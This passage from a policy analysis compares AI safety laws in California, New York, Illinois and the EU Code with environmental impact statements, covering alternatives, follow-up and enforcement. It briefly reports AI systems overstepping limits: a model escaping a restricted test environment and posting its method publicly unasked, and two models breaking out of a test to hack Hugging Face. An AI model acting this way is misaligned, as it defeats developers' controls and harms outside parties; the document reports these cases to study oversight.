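All three states let developers release a frontier model once they have published the required information. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* describes the version of New York's law signed in December 2025 as prohibiting deployments that posed a risk of critical harm. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no such prohibition.

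The states do require large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework rules out releasing any model that gives beginners serious help in making a virus, releasing one would break the law. In this respect the state laws are stricter than NEPA. But the company can change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reason for the change, so the public might not learn that the company had relaxed a rule until after the release.

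The European Code explicitly bars a signatory from developing, selling or using a model unless it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and keep it off the market if necessary. Here too, the company makes the judgment, but the Commission can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

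### Comparison with an environmental impact statement

| Element of an impact statement | California and New York | Illinois | EU, for signatories of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the action | Release date, intended uses and restrictions | Same | Also training methods, expected uses and plans for the next six months |
| Alternatives, including not proceeding | None | None | No comparison, but the company must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable |
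| Forecast of effects | Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Same | Likelihood and severity of each systemic risk |
| Public comment | None | None | None on a particular model; consultation is optional |
| Official who must respond | Only to review incident reports | Same | None, though the AI Office can investigate |
| Follow-up | Incident reports and a yearly review of the framework | Same, plus a yearly audit | Incident reports, monitoring and updated Model Reports |

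The missing comparison of alternatives matters because a developer usually has options besides releasing a model or abandoning it. It could wait three months, limit access to vetted users, or remove a dangerous skill first. The state laws require a company to explain how it reviews its risk assessments before a release, but not which other options it considered. The Code comes slightly closer, because a Model Report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, which shows how much depends on the safeguards working.

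The Code is also the only one of these regimes that covers more than catastrophic risks. Its systemic risks include threats to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Every signatory must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company decides whether any other risk is systemic, so it could study whether millions of people were becoming emotionally dependent on its chatbot, or conclude that this was outside the Code. The Code does not specifically require companies to forecast effects on employment, and the state laws do not cover those effects at all.

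Follow-up is the strongest part of these laws, and NEPA has few comparable requirements. Signatories must update a Model Report when events undermine its conclusions, and normally every six months for their most capable models. They must also give outside evaluators free access to models on the market, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days. When setting safety margins, they must consider how accurate similar past assessments were. The state laws do not require companies to compare forecasts with outcomes in this way.

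### The system card for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about three months after SB 53 took effect. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it only to selected organisations to find and repair weaknesses in important software. This release probably counts as a deployment under SB 53, because these partners were using the model for that work and not just evaluating it.

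The card, which is more than 200 pages long, describes the action thoroughly, including the model's training, its test results and the reason for the limited release. It also examines the model's possible welfare, which none of these laws requires.

The card also contains a forecast that catastrophic risks remain low. Much of the evidence concerns how the model behaved in tests. In one test, researchers told an early version to try to escape from a restricted computer environment. It succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on obscure public websites. Such tests are better evidence of how the model behaves than of what would happen to hospitals or banks once similar models became common.

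The card is unusual in reporting a decision against general release. Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, had not required this decision. A legal duty to follow that policy would therefore not have prevented a general release.

An impact statement would have compared the limited release with other options, such as a longer list of partners or no release until the partners had repaired the worst flaws. It would also have considered people outside the programme. For example, a small hospital whose software supplier was not a partner might get no early help but face the same attackers later.

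Public comment could have improved the plan. Volunteers who maintain free software might have said how many reported flaws they could repair in a week, and an official would have had to answer them. The most useful addition would have been a prediction of how many serious flaws the partners would repair within six months, because anyone could later have checked it against the result.

### Early evidence on compliance and enforcement

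In February 2026, in the first prominent accusation under SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods. A company's duty to follow its own framework is hard to enforce if the framework is vague enough for the company to plausibly dispute what it requires.

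Incident reporting has an even larger gap, because the state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A break-in that injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage would normally count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. California might therefore have had no right to a report when two OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, an incident OpenAI confirmed in July.

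The European Code covers such cases better. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They have 15 days to report serious harm to a person's mental health, so the Code could apply to the chatbot delusions that the state definitions don't cover.

But a duty to report did not keep the EU well informed in July. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. This does not prove that OpenAI broke the Code, because a company can publish a blog post before its five-day reporting deadline.

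The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are the right questions, but the Commission asked them four months after the hack.

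The state laws will take longer to judge because their incident reports are confidential. California will start publishing anonymized summaries in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

### Whether the laws are enough

Supporters think the state laws collect evidence without locking in rules that may soon be wrong. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch", and this was deliberate. Brookings argues that yearly updates, regular summaries and incident reports create "a continuous feedback loop" instead of a single check.

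*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study of SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, warns that acting too early could entrench bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed. Singer and colleagues think SB 53 helps by producing evidence for later laws, but they say California still needs better evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

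One member of the study's writing group has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves do not discredit the study, which mostly concerns how to carry out the law.

Critics object that companies are assessing themselves. A blog post on the Illinois law quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, as saying that AI companies "grade their own homework". An open letter to European leaders from three civil society groups makes the same point about the EU, where the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the groups want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, and that two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell support them.

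The critics are right about California. SB 53 gives officials no power to test a model and no routine right to read what a company has redacted, although Singer and colleagues describe the state's approach as trusting companies while officials verify what they say. Companies must keep the redacted passages for five years, so the attorney general could try to obtain them in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect something. The criticism is weaker for Europe, where officials receive nearly unredacted reports and can test the models themselves, though they have no record yet of doing so.

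Outside checks would not supply the missing parts of an impact statement, because an auditor could confirm every sentence of a transparency report without asking why the company had not chosen an alternative, such as waiting three months. New York could begin to fill this gap without a new statute, because its office is allowed to add reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. The office could ask each large developer for two pages on the alternatives it rejected, although a developer might well argue in court that this exceeded the office's powers.
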